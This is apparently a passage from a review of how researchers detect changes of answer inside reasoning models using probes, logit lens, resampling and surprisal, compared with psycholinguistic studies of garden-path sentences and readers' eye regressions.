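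### One token is usually not enough

Linear probes did little better than chance at predicting R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux. Averaged over positions in the trace, the best linear probe predicted it 31.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for chance and 88.0% for the attention probe. Boppana and colleagues infer that R1 updates its current answer at particular tokens, which the attention probe can find, rather than storing it in every token's state. This fits the way a transformer works, since attention gives later tokens access to an earlier state without copying it into each one.

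The comparison probably understates what linear probes can do. The linear probe used the training settings that had worked best for the attention probe, and results can depend on these settings: the attention probe fell to 25.5% with a much lower learning rate. The linear probe also had to use the same weights at every position. Linear probes trained for a single position can do better, as the carry probes below show.

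A more powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This is a weak test, because no probe could learn to predict the answers to new questions from random labels, however much computation it did. Transfer to a different dataset is better evidence. The R1 probe trained on MMLU-Redux averaged 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond, and further training on 19 of the new questions made almost no difference. A probe that had only learned facts from the MMLU questions would be unlikely to transfer this well.

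They also tested four smaller models trained on R1's output. Average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. The larger the model, the earlier the probes could usually read its answer, and the smaller models showed less of a gap between probe and monitor in the first half of the trace. We would expect this if larger models can recall more answers without reasoning. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller models are built on Qwen2.5, a different model family from R1, and at 14 billion parameters the probes failed at most layers, possibly because of unstable training.

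In the smaller models, probe accuracy rose during the trace while the accuracy of forced answers stayed flat. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted in mid-calculation builds a plausible answer from whatever it was just computing. If so, the interruption causes some of the internal revisions detected by forced answering in small models.

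### Smooth averages and sudden changes

The accuracy curves on GPQA-Diamond rise gradually, but R1 could still become certain suddenly within each trace. Suppose that in each of ten traces the probability of the final answer jumps from 25% to 95% at a single step, and that the jump comes in a different tenth of each trace. The average would then rise in a straight line from 25% to 95%, by 7 points per tenth.

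Psychologists have long known about this problem. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* repeats a warning from Estes that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual ones. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, the average curve looks continuous although each mouse improved rather quickly, at its own time. Single cases don't always show whether a change was gradual or sudden, either. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, about half of the single recordings of brain activity fitted a ramp best and half a step.

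In reasoning traces, Hwang and colleagues locate the jump in the correct answer's probability by comparing the average over the four steps before each position with the average over the four steps after it. As with the commitment boundary, every rising series has a largest rise, so researchers need another rule to distinguish a jump from a steady climb. For resampled answers, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counts a climb as sudden if a single step accounts for at least half of the total rise, and as gradual otherwise. Researchers could apply the same rule to probe readings.

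Averages hide revisions in other ways too. If one trace moves from A to B while another moves from B to A, the average probability of each answer may not change. The brief flips that Datta and colleagues found in forced answers also disappear in an average. The mix of traces can also change along the curve. David had 1,500 traces at four tokens but only 566 at 512, because the traces for easier problems had ended. The probe's overall accuracy therefore fell, even though it held nearly steady within each difficulty group. Boppana and colleagues avoid this by measuring position as a percentage of each trace. But the halfway point may then be step 5 in one trace and step 50 in another, which spreads any jumps out further.

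Their accuracy curves also measure how well the probe predicts each trace's eventual answer, so some rise toward the end is guaranteed. Once the answer appears in the trace, the probe can read it from the text. The height of the curve at the start and the difference between question sets are the informative parts.

### How often text and lens agree

Li and colleagues compared text and activations at each step instead of averaging over many traces first. They ran nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. After every step, they checked whether the model had committed to the correct answer and whether that answer, or a close variant, had appeared anywhere in the trace so far. They counted the model as committed if the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3.

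The two judgements matched at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4.4% on the planning task ProsQA, for Qwen2.5-32B, to 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Li and colleagues then applied five detectors to the mismatches.

| Type of mismatch | What the detector looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | A mismatch at a step where the lens probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
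| Hidden reasoning | A large change in the lens probability from one step to the next, with no change in whether the text has stated the answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | A confident disagreement between lens and text | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement that ends in agreement, with no explicit revision in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The lens settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it | 1.4% |

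One step can count as several types. Contradictory states and premature convergence are nearly the same, since their severity scores have a correlation of 0.937 across 12,004 responses.

Li and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text that the model writes after committing to an answer. The detector doesn't require this, because it would also flag a step where the reading stays near zero while the answer is already in the text. In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, however, the average lens probability was 0.851, so most of them were probably written after the model committed. The committed answer never changed during these steps, but that was nearly guaranteed, because the detector selects steps where the reading hardly moves.

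Hidden reasoning sounds like a model revising its answer internally without stating the revision. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B's probability for the correct answer rose from 0.12 to 0.67 while the model was writing out the substitution of x = 3 into an equation. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model made an inference outside the visible trace. But the substitution is itself an inference in the visible trace, and it may have determined the answer.

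The egg trace shows how the detector can go wrong. If the lens probability of 43 rose sharply at "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48", the step would count as hidden reasoning because 43 doesn't appear until the next sentence, even though the text announces and explains the correction. In another example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16 in a step where the lens probability of 16 was 0.00. The probability reached 1.00 only at the next step, which stated 16 as the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in such derivations the lens may capture commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

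Silent error correction has a similar problem because its definition doesn't require an error. Suppose a model favours 43 from the beginning and writes a faultless solution that reaches 43 in its fourth sentence. The lens reading and the text differ for three steps and then match, and the text contains no explicit revision, so the pattern fits the definition. The overlaps between detectors suggest that this happens often. In 2,320 responses with silent error correction, at least one other detector always fired too. In a rougher audit of 9,613 mismatched steps, silent error correction most often coincided with premature convergence, which is what early commitment followed by a plain statement of the answer would produce. The 19.9% and 5.2% figures probably include some unstated revisions, but these detectors can't separate them out, so neither figure estimates how often models change their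 minds without saying so.

### The choices behind the 61.9%

Both judgements concern only the correct answer, which is 43 in the egg problem. If a model favours 41 throughout and ends on 41, the lens probability of 43 stays low and the text never mentions 43. The two judgements then agree at every step, even if the model committed to 41 long before writing it. The measure therefore does not detect early commitment to a wrong answer or a switch from one wrong answer to another.

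The text judgement relies on string matching, which can't distinguish stating an answer from mentioning it. A model that goes through all the options of a multiple-choice question will mention the correct one early. If a model considers 43, rejects it and concludes 41, string matching still counts 43 as stated from its first mention onward.

The 0.3 threshold seems to matter less. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.5 for eight of the models, mean agreement stayed between 55.6% and 55.8%, presumably because few readings fall in that range. The same eight models average 62.7% in the main results, so the two calculations must differ in some other way. But a reading above 0.3 for the correct answer can fall short of commitment as defined earlier, because another answer could have a probability of 0.6.

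Agreement also needs a baseline. In a five-step trace that states its answer only at the end, a broken lens that always read zero would agree with the text at 80% of steps. High agreement can therefore mean that the lens detected nothing. The MMLU-Pro results look suspicious for this reason. Agreement is between 89% and 92% for four of the nine models and between 12% and 26% for the other five. Models of similar size and from the same family appear in both groups. The split seems more likely to come from how models format or tokenize their answers than from how they reason.

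Li and colleagues checked the lens against other readouts. A tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer, agreed with it at over 99% of steps. Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a separate prompt and lets the model put it into words, agreed at about 75%. Nearly all the disagreements were signals that only Patchscopes detected, so the lens may be missing some commitments. These checks support the lens for reading one token's probability, but they don't validate the choice of token or the string matching.

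### Reversals in a model that reasons without text

Researchers can also study revisions in models that reason without writing anything, though they then have no text to compare the revisions with. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same block of layers before it produces a token. Its developers trained it with a random number of repetitions, so its output stage works after any of them. For example, decoding the state after repetition 12 gives the distribution the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The readout is therefore exact, unlike a logit lens applied to a layer that does not normally feed the output.

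Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 four-option questions with 30 repetitions each, and presented every question in 25 different answer orders. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three consecutive repetitions, a different answer later led for at least three, and the model ended on the second. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, the model first settled on "fish" when asked what starfish are classified as, then moved to "echinoderm".

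The abandoned answer was usually the one that looked most plausible on the surface. In 72% of reversals, it was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, measured by sentence-embedding similarity. It was the second closest in 22% and the least similar in 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so either no reversal abandoned a correct answer, which would be surprising, or the table leaves those reversals out. If only the three wrong options count, chance is 33% rather than the 25% Cui and Ye use, but 72% is well above both.

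The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals, so nearly half replaced one wrong answer with another. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal. This must be a relative difference, because a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy in the remaining cases at 18%, worse than guessing. The higher accuracy doesn't show that reversing helped, since the questions that led to reversals may have differed from the rest.

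The pattern resembles the deer sentence, except that nothing in Huginn's input corresponds to *ran*, since the model has the whole question from the beginning. The experiment shows that a language model can hold one answer, drop it and settle on another without writing a word. It tested only one small model on 260 questions, so it can't establish whether models that write chains of thought also do this between words.

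### Readable information that the model may not use

A probe can learn any pattern in the activations that predicts its labels. The model's later layers may use a different pattern or not use the information at all. To find out whether the model uses a pattern, researchers have to change that pattern and see whether the output changes as expected.

Dalton did this with addition, where the intermediate results are known exactly. In 27 + 15, the units add up to 12, so 1 is carried into the tens column and the answer is 42. A model that lost the carry would answer 32. Dalton trained linear probes on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in post-training and one fully trained, to predict whether a column receives a carry. At the last token of the prompt, the probes were right 71% and 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two-thirds of the way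 through the trace, their accuracy was only 57% and 61%.

Dalton then tried to reverse the carry in three ways, using problems where a successful reversal would change exactly one digit of the answer. The first, steering, pushed the state along the probe's direction to the value typical of the opposite carry. Its effect was no greater than that of equally large pushes in random directions. The second used training to find a part of the state that could be swapped between two problems. The part it found made up about half the state, yet swapping it produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of test cases for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. The third, activation patching, replaced the states at eight tokens just before the model worked on the column, but never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs.

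The model may still use the carry information despite these failures. The information may be spread over more tokens and layers than the interventions covered, or the model may encode it nonlinearly. Probes that are right about three-quarters of the time may also have found only a rough direction. Still, the results show that a successful probe doesn't prove that it has found the variable the model computes with.

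Final answers may be easier to control than carries. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering along the direction of a probe for the final answer changed models' answers. Li and colleagues report that weakening the answer token's direction changed whether the response was correct in up to 55% of cases, though that figure comes from 20 questions at the most effective of four strengths. A strength of 1 removes the direction from the state, while a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. At the higher strengths, some responses became repeated fragments of the answer word, so a changed answer may show only that the intervention damaged the model's ability to write that word.

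Dalton's caution that a model can have an answer available without having settled on it also applies to probes. In the addition problems, forced answers were often correct before any reasoning, became mostly wrong in the middle of the trace, and recovered only near the end. The caution matters less for the R1 results on MMLU-Redux, where forced answers also matched the final answer early on, so the model's own output supported the probe's reading. It matters more for the smaller distilled models, whose forced answers did not improve along with the probe.

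## Surprisal and the size of a belief update

Forced answers, resampling and probes all show which answer a model favours. Psycholinguists can't read off a person's interpretation like this in the middle of a sentence, so they usually infer a change from how long each word takes to read, and compare that time with how improbable the word was. Researchers can compute the same improbability for every token of a trace with very little extra computation, but it's less clear that this can reveal an internal revision. Even in human readers, improbability accounts for only part of how a garden-path sentence is processed, and a reasoning model writes its own text, so little of it is unexpected.

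### Surprisal at the disambiguation point

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. If the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

Levy (2013), in *Memory and surprisal in human sentence comprehension*, works through the example *When the dog scratched the vet and his new assistant removed the muzzle*. As in the deer sentence, readers first take *the vet and his new assistant* as the object of *scratched*, and *removed* rules that out. Levy wrote a small grammar with a probability for every rule. After *assistant*, the grammar gives the object reading a probability of 0.826 and the correct reading, in which the vet and the assistant are the subject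 of a new clause, a probability of 0.174. *Removed* has a 0.2 chance of coming next on the subject reading and no chance on the object reading, so

P(*removed*) = 0.826 × 0 + 0.174 × 0.2 = 0.0348

which is a surprisal of 4.85 bits. A comma after *scratched* leaves only the subject reading. The probability of *removed* is then 0.2 and its surprisal 2.32 bits, the figure Levy gives for a version with an explicit object (*scratched its owner*), which removes the ambiguity in the same way. The missing comma therefore costs about 2.5 bits. The cost depends on how strongly the grammar favours the wrong reading. In a refined grammar, where *scratched* usually takes an object and *arrived* usually doesn't, *removed* has 8.04 bits after *scratched* and 3.20 after *arrived*.

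John Hale proposed in 2001 that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal, an idea now called surprisal theory. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. On this account, a reader keeps many analyses in parallel, and the effort at each word comes from shifting resources between them. The theory explains the difficulty of *ran* in the deer sentence by the word's improbability, without a separate process of reanalysis. If, as the theory implies, every bit of surprisal adds the same number of milliseconds to reading time, researchers can measure that increase on ordinary sentences and use it to predict the slowdown in garden-path sentences.

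### How much of the slowdown surprisal explains

van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, tested this prediction with two recurrent neural networks, an older kind of language model. One was an existing model trained on Wikipedia. They trained the other themselves on dialogue from soap operas, in case encyclopedia text had made complex sentences look too normal. On ordinary sentences, each bit of surprisal added about 2 ms of reading time, spread over the words that followed. Surprisal correctly predicted that readers would slow down in all three kinds of garden-path sentence they examined, but greatly underestimated by how much. Some earlier experiments had found even larger slowdowns. To explain one of 70 ms at a more generous 4 ms per bit, the disambiguating word would have to be about 185,000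 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in its control.

Huang et al. (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 participants, who pressed a key to reveal each word. The slowdowns below show how much longer participants took to read the word after *remained*, where the effect was largest, than they did in an unambiguous version of the same sentence.

| Garden-path sentence | First interpretation | Slowdown |
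|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb *remained* relatively calm | The girl gave the lamb food | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb *remained* relatively calm | The girl attacked the lamb | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb *remained* relatively calm | The girl located the lamb | 64 ms |

For sentences like the one with *fed*, surprisal from GPT-2, a small 2019 transformer, predicted a slowdown of 7.1 ms, and surprisal from a recurrent network predicted 6.6 ms. For the *found* type, the observed effect was about ten times the predicted one. The models also predicted similar effects for all three types, so changing the number of milliseconds per bit by the same amount for every type could not fix the mismatch.

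Reanalysis may not fully explain why readers slow down more than surprisal predicts, because the same thing happens where reanalysis can't succeed. Huang et al. also tested plain agreement errors such as *Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately*, which have no correct analysis to switch to. Readers slowed down by 57 ms, seven times the prediction, though they may still have looked for another analysis.

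Language models may be less surprised than people because they keep more analyses of a sentence available. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with models that build explicit syntactic trees, or parses, and use them to predict the next word. They varied the number of parses the model kept after each word from 1 to 1,000. The predicted slowdowns were largest with roughly 2 to 10 parses, when the model had often dropped the correct parse before it reached the disambiguating word. They were smallest with a single parse, because the model's parses were then so poor that surprisal was high even in the unambiguous sentences.

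But the predictions remained far too small at every setting, even when Timkey and colleagues deleted all the correct parses by hand. In Levy's small grammar, that would make the surprisal of *removed* infinite, because the word is impossible on the object reading. The trained models still gave the disambiguating word some probability on a reading that makes it ungrammatical. The result is therefore evidence against memory limits being the whole explanation, but the models may also give ungrammatical continuations too much probability.

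Surprisal theory could still hold despite these findings if readers' word probabilities differ from those of language models. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that its surprisal matched human reading times. The fine-tuned models also captured the slowdowns on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs, and they predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before. This shows that some set of word probabilities fits both kinds of data, but not that readers have those probabilities, since the training used the reading times that the theory is meant to explain. The paper also raises the question of what evidence could then falsify the theory.

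Eye movements suggest that surprisal explains only part of reading difficulty. In Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, 368 people read whole sentences while a camera tracked their eyes. When readers moved forward after the disambiguating word, language-model surprisal largely explained the extra time they had spent on it. None of 409 sets of surprisal estimates explained how often readers went back, or how long they then spent rereading.

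### Whether a longer-held analysis is harder to give up

Some theories of parsing hold that an analysis reinforces itself while the reader holds it. They predict digging-in, where a garden-path misreading becomes harder to abandon the longer it lasts. Surprisal theory predicts no such effect unless the extra words change what is likely to come next.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, tested this with sentences such as *Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed*. The longer version has *the policy for hiring*, so readers can hold the wrong reading for two more words. In the first experiment, 167 participants built each sentence by choosing between two possible next words. In the second, 225 participants revealed the words one at a time. If digging-in occurs, the missing comma or object should slow people more in the long version than in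 the short one.

Neither experiment reliably showed that length increased the garden-path effect. In the first, the estimated probability of such an increase was 71%, short of the 97.5% that Maina-Kilaas and Levy required. The position of the disambiguating word seemed to matter more. When it ended the sentence, the probabilities that length made the garden path harder, an effect called digging-in, were 97.4% and 92.6% in the two experiments. When the sentence continued, the probabilities that length made it easier were 76% and 83%. Readers do additional work at the end of a sentence, and the best-known earlier evidence for digging-in came entirely from sentences that ended on the disambiguating word. The new results undermine that evidence, but they don't establish that longer garden paths are easier, because that trend also fell short of the threshold.

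A counterpart in reasoning traces would be an answer that becomes harder to overturn the longer the model has favoured it. He and colleagues found that models grow surer of their initial leanings, which is compatible with this, but they compared beliefs at the beginning and end of the reasoning without varying how long the model held them. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies this duration.

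Counting revisions in existing traces wouldn't show whether answers become harder to revise as they age. Suppose that half of a model's early answers are well supported and never change, while the other half have a 20% chance of changing at each step. At the first step, 10% of all answers change. After five steps, many of the weak answers have changed, and only about 25% of the unchanged answers are weak, so the revision rate among them falls to about 5%. The old answers look entrenched, although no individual answer has become harder to revise. A proper test would take one trace with a wrong intermediate result, add different amounts of neutral text after that result, and then supply the same correction.

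### Surprise without a change of answer

Part of a word's surprisal may have nothing to do with sentence structure. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, tried to isolate the part that does. They trained a parser to assign probabilities to every possible tree for a whole sentence when it can see only the first few words. They then compared the probabilities just before a word (q) with those just after it (p), using the Rényi divergence

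Dα(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ p(x) × (p(x)/q(x))^(α−1)

where the sum runs over all trees x. The result is zero if the word changes nothing. The parameter α determines which changes count most, and higher values emphasize changes in the most probable trees. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most common measure of the distance between two distributions.

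This belief update was the only measure Zhou and colleagues compared that put the three sentence types in the order Huang et al. had found. Higher values of α brought the predicted slowdowns closer to the human ones, though the predictions remained too small. The correct order is encouraging but modest evidence, because three items have only six possible orders, and preliminary tests with a different style of tree or a different formula often gave the wrong one. The human order isn't entirely settled either. In the data that van Schijndel and Linzen used, the *attacked* type slowed readers by 28 ms and the *fed* type by 22 ms, the reverse of the order Huang et al. found, though different people had read each type. Within a single type, the belief update was no better than simpler measures at predicting which sentences people found hardest.

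The distinction between surprise and belief update is useful whether or not this particular measure succeeds. When α approaches 1, and all the probabilities come from a single model, surprisal splits exactly into two parts:

surprisal of a word = belief update + average surprisal of the word once the belief has been updated

In Levy's example, *removed* raises the probability of the subject reading from 0.174 to 1, a KL belief update of about 2.5 bits. The other 2.3 bits of the verb's surprisal are its surprisal given the subject reading, which is its total surprisal in the version with a comma. Neither part can be negative, so the update can never exceed the surprisal.

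The same split works for a reasoning trace if final answers replace syntactic trees. The belief update is the distance between the answer distributions before and after a piece of text. Suppose the egg trace mentions that the boxes came from a shop called Przybylski's. The name might have a surprisal of 15 bits, but the probability that the model ends on 43 would stay the same, so all 15 bits would belong to the second part of the split. A peak in surprisal alone is therefore poor evidence of an internal revision, because names, unusual phrasing and arbitrary choices of notation also produce peaks.

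### The least surprisal that a change of answer requires

The opposite inference is safer, at least for resampled answers. Suppose the model has a 0.2 chance of ending on 43. It then writes a passage x, after which the chance is 0.8. The model could have reached 43 with or without x, so the original 0.2 must include every case in which it writes x and then ends on 43:

0.2 ≥ P(x) × 0.8

P(x) can therefore be at most 0.25, so x has a surprisal of at least 2 bits. In general, a passage that raises an answer's probability from a to b has a surprisal of at least log₂(b/a). This bound also applies when an answer's probability falls, because the combined probability of the other answers must rise. If the probability of 43 drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The passage then has a probability of at most 1/7, the same limit that the no-drift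 rule gave earlier, and a surprisal of at least 2.8 bits.

The Rényi divergence gives the same bound in another form. With only two possible answers, the shift from 0.2 to 0.8 is an update of 1.2 bits by the KL divergence and 1.7 bits by the Rényi divergence with α = 2. As α increases, the Rényi divergence approaches 2 bits.

This bound could reduce the amount of resampling researchers need to do. Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute, but surprisal can be calculated from the probabilities the model already produces. If a sentence has a total surprisal of 0.1 bits, it can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 1.07, for example from 0.2 to 0.214. Researchers could skip such sentences and resample only in the rest. They would have to add up the surprisal of all the tokens in a passage, since twenty tokens of 0.1 bits each allow the change from 0.2 to 0.8.

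The bound doesn't hold for forced answers. They come from interrupting the text with an answer prompt, so their current probabilities don't have to be an average of their later ones. If the model is almost certain to correct "46" in the egg trace, the correction has almost no surprisal, but the forced answer can still switch from 41 to 43.

A calculation without any error can also bring a forced answer from wrong to right with hardly any surprisal. In long addition, the preceding text may almost completely determine each digit, yet the forced answers in Dalton's addition problems recovered only near the end.

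### Why a model's own trace rarely surprises it

In the deer sentence, *ran* comes from a writer who knows how the sentence ends, and its surprisal shows how badly the reader's expectations have failed. A reasoning model draws each token from its own expectations. If the possible next tokens w have probabilities p(w), the average surprisal of the token it draws is

Σ p(w) × (−log₂ p(w))

A token's expected surprisal equals the entropy of the distribution it is drawn from, which measures how spread out that distribution is. In the earlier example, the next token is "48" with probability 0.6 or "46" with probability 0.4. Their surprisals are 0.74 and 1.32 bits, and the weighted average is 0.97 bits, which is the entropy. Drawing "46" is slightly unlucky, but it isn't evidence against the model's prediction.

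So surprisal in a self-written trace mostly shows where the model had several ways to continue, and only some of that uncertainty concerns the answer. In the same example, the chance of ending on 43 was 70% before the token, and it rose to 90% after "48" or fell to 40% after "46". Averaged over the two tokens, the KL belief update is 0.21 bits, about a fifth of the entropy.

The equality holds only if researchers compute surprisal from the same distribution that produced the tokens. Many systems lower the temperature or discard improbable tokens before sampling, which makes high-surprisal tokens even rarer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so that token's surprisal reflects only how much probability the model gave to the others.

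Something like *ran* can only enter a trace from outside the model. Researchers can insert a fact or an error, as when Yee and colleagues altered a number and Kou and colleagues planted an arithmetic slip, or they can score a trace written by a person or a different model. Agents that use a calculator or a search engine are a more natural case, because they receive results they didn't write and may not expect. The minimum surprisal still applies to such text because it depends only on the model's own probabilities, but the no-drift rule doesn't apply because the model didn't generate the text.

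Each method needs a control, since foreign text can be surprising just because of its style. Ding measures the strength of a garden path as the surprisal of the disambiguating word without the comma minus its surprisal with the comma, which cancels out how rare the word is. For the egg problem, researchers could compare the surprisal of an inserted "4 × 12 is 48" after "Four boxes of 12 make 46 eggs" with its surprisal after "There are four boxes of 12 eggs". Ding also keeps sentences identical up to the ambiguous noun phrase and varies only the continuation, which changes the size of the surprise but not the initial commitment. Researchers could do the same by inserting different kinds of facts.

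Surprisal in these designs would show that the text conflicted with the model's expectations. Researchers would still have to resample before and after the insertion to find out whether the answer changed. Small effects would be hard to interpret, because handwritten insertions had little effect in Macar and colleagues' experiments.

### Entropy, information peaks and longer reasoning

Most work on information in reasoning traces has used text the model wrote itself, so it measures where the trace could have gone differently. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy at each token in traces from Qwen3 models. More than half of the tokens had almost zero entropy. The tokens with the highest entropy included many words that connect or redirect steps, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Restricting reinforcement learning to the top fifth of tokens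 by entropy worked about as well as training on all tokens, and worked better for the larger models.

These tokens evidently matter for training, but high entropy at "wait" doesn't mean that the answer is in doubt, because "Wait", "So" and "Now" might all lead to 43. To find out whether it is, researchers have to follow the alternatives to their final answers, as Bigelow and colleagues did. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* uses entropy more practically, to signal when to prompt a model to reconsider.

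In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring information about the answer. They estimated the mutual information between the model's internal state at each step and a representation of the correct answer, and found a few sharp peaks. The states at these peaks often corresponded to words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Therefore". Preventing the model from writing such words reduced its accuracy, while suppressing the same number of other tokens did little harm.

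An information peak of this kind differs from a peak in surprisal, and neither is a belief update. The information estimate describes a statistical relationship across many problems, so it can't show whether the favoured answer changed in one trace. It also concerns only the correct answer, so a model might switch from one wrong answer to another without showing a peak. Several peaks might also appear even if the model favoured the correct answer throughout.

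Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave DeepSeek-R1 garden-path sentences with comprehension questions, so the ambiguous text again came from outside the model. R1 reasoned for longer on average about these sentences than about versions without the ambiguity. The length of its reasoning correlated at −0.54 with human accuracy, so R1 tended to write more about the questions that people got wrong more often.

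The correlation suggests that similar items are difficult for both, but length is a crude measure of revision. R1 had the whole sentence and the question before it started reasoning, so *ran* wasn't new information partway through the trace. Some of the questions are also hard for reasons other than syntax. The deer sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted, and a model could write many sentences about that without ever favouring the wrong reading. Forcing answers or resampling at points along the same traces could show whether the longer ones contain more changes of answer or only more discussion.

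## Looking back at earlier text after an error

In Timkey and colleagues' experiment, surprisal could not explain how often readers looked back after a disambiguating word. These backward eye movements, called regressions, seem to be the most direct evidence of reanalysis because they show which earlier words a reader returns to. A language model can also return to earlier text, either by drawing on earlier tokens through attention or by restating the problem or redoing a calculation in its trace.

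### What a regression records

An eye tracker records where a reader's eyes rest, for how long and in what order. Researchers use this record to calculate how long the eyes first stayed on each word, whether they then moved from it back to earlier text, and whether they returned to it later. In *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors*, Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026) cite an estimate that 5–20% of eye movements in reading go backward.

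In 1982, Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner recorded readers' eye movements on garden-path sentences and proposed that regressions are selective, meaning that a reader whose analysis has failed returns to where it went wrong and analyses that part again. In the deer sentence, a reader would look back from *ran* to *hunted the deer* instead of starting over at *While*. This would explain why regressions are especially likely to start at the disambiguating word.

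Researchers still disagree about whether readers correct their interpretation of a sentence when they go back to it. Clark and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Christianson and colleagues in which rereading did not improve comprehension of garden-path sentences. They also cite an experiment by Paape and Vasishth in which readers pressed a key to go back, apparently to confirm an interpretation rather than to replace it. Readers sometimes go back for other reasons, such as the layout of the page, and may also do so because they weren't paying attention the first time.

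### Separating the misreading from the repair

*Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) tries to separate these possibilities with a statistical model that treats each trial as a path through a tree. The tree branches first on whether the reader is attentive, and then on whether an attentive reader is garden-pathed. A garden-pathed reader either goes back to reread or reanalyses the sentence mentally without going back, and either attempt can fail. Readers can also go back without having been garden-pathed, for example to check an interpretation. Each path predicts a reading time, whether the reader goes back, and how the reader answers a question or judges the sentence's grammaticality at the end.

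The researchers fitted this model to six existing experiments that used four reading methods. They estimated that people read attentively in 90–92% of trials. Readers were garden-pathed in 18–20% of trials even when the sentence was unambiguous, and ambiguity raised this by 42 to 55 percentage points. Being garden-pathed added only 11–18 ms to the reading time by itself, whereas reanalysing without looking back at earlier text added 441–494 ms.

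A moderate average slowdown can therefore come from a large delay in a minority of trials. The *attacked* sentences in Huang et al.'s experiment slowed readers by 150 ms on average. If reanalysis adds about 470 ms, it would need to occur in only about a third of trials to produce that average.

In the experiments that allowed rereading, readers misled by a garden-path sentence chose to reread 19–31% of the time. Rereading led to the correct analysis in an estimated 67–74% of attempts, compared with 40–43% when readers reanalyzed the sentence without rereading. This seems to contradict the finding that rereading doesn't help, but the 67–74% estimate is probably too high because the model that produced it overestimates how often people understand ambiguous sentences after rereading.

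The tree model predicted held-out data much better than a regression based on GPT-2 surprisal, mostly because of trials in which people had long reading times or went back to earlier text. Paape and colleagues suggest that people may have recovery mechanisms that language models lack. Some of the advantage may instead arise because the surprisal regression assumed a single distribution of reading times, while the tree model allowed a mixture of fast and slow trials. Adding surprisal to the tree model improved its predictions slightly.

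### Where readers look for a mistake

Clark and colleagues studied sentences whose most likely problem is a wrong word. In *The boy licked the big round ball into the net*, *licked* is probably a mistake for *kicked*. The sentence starts the same way as *The boy licked the big round lollipop with delight*, so readers have no sign of the mistake until they reach *ball*.

Two hundred people read text on a blurred screen that was sharp only in a small area around the mouse pointer, so the experiment recorded hand movements as a substitute for eye movements. The table gives the change in regressions relative to a plausible sentence, in log-odds and beyond any change at the words in between.

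| Sentence | Leaving the ending backward | Returning to the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The boy *licked* the big round ball into the net | +0.33 | +0.37 |
| The boy *read* the big round ball into the net | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| The boy kicked the big round *breath after the run* | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| The boy *kjcked* the big round ball into the net | −0.45 | 0.00 |

Readers went back more often from all three implausible endings, but returned to the verb more often only when replacing it would have fixed the sentence. This is hard to explain if surprise makes people reread everything. When the verb was misspelled as *kjcked*, readers went back from the ending less often, probably because they had already noticed the error.

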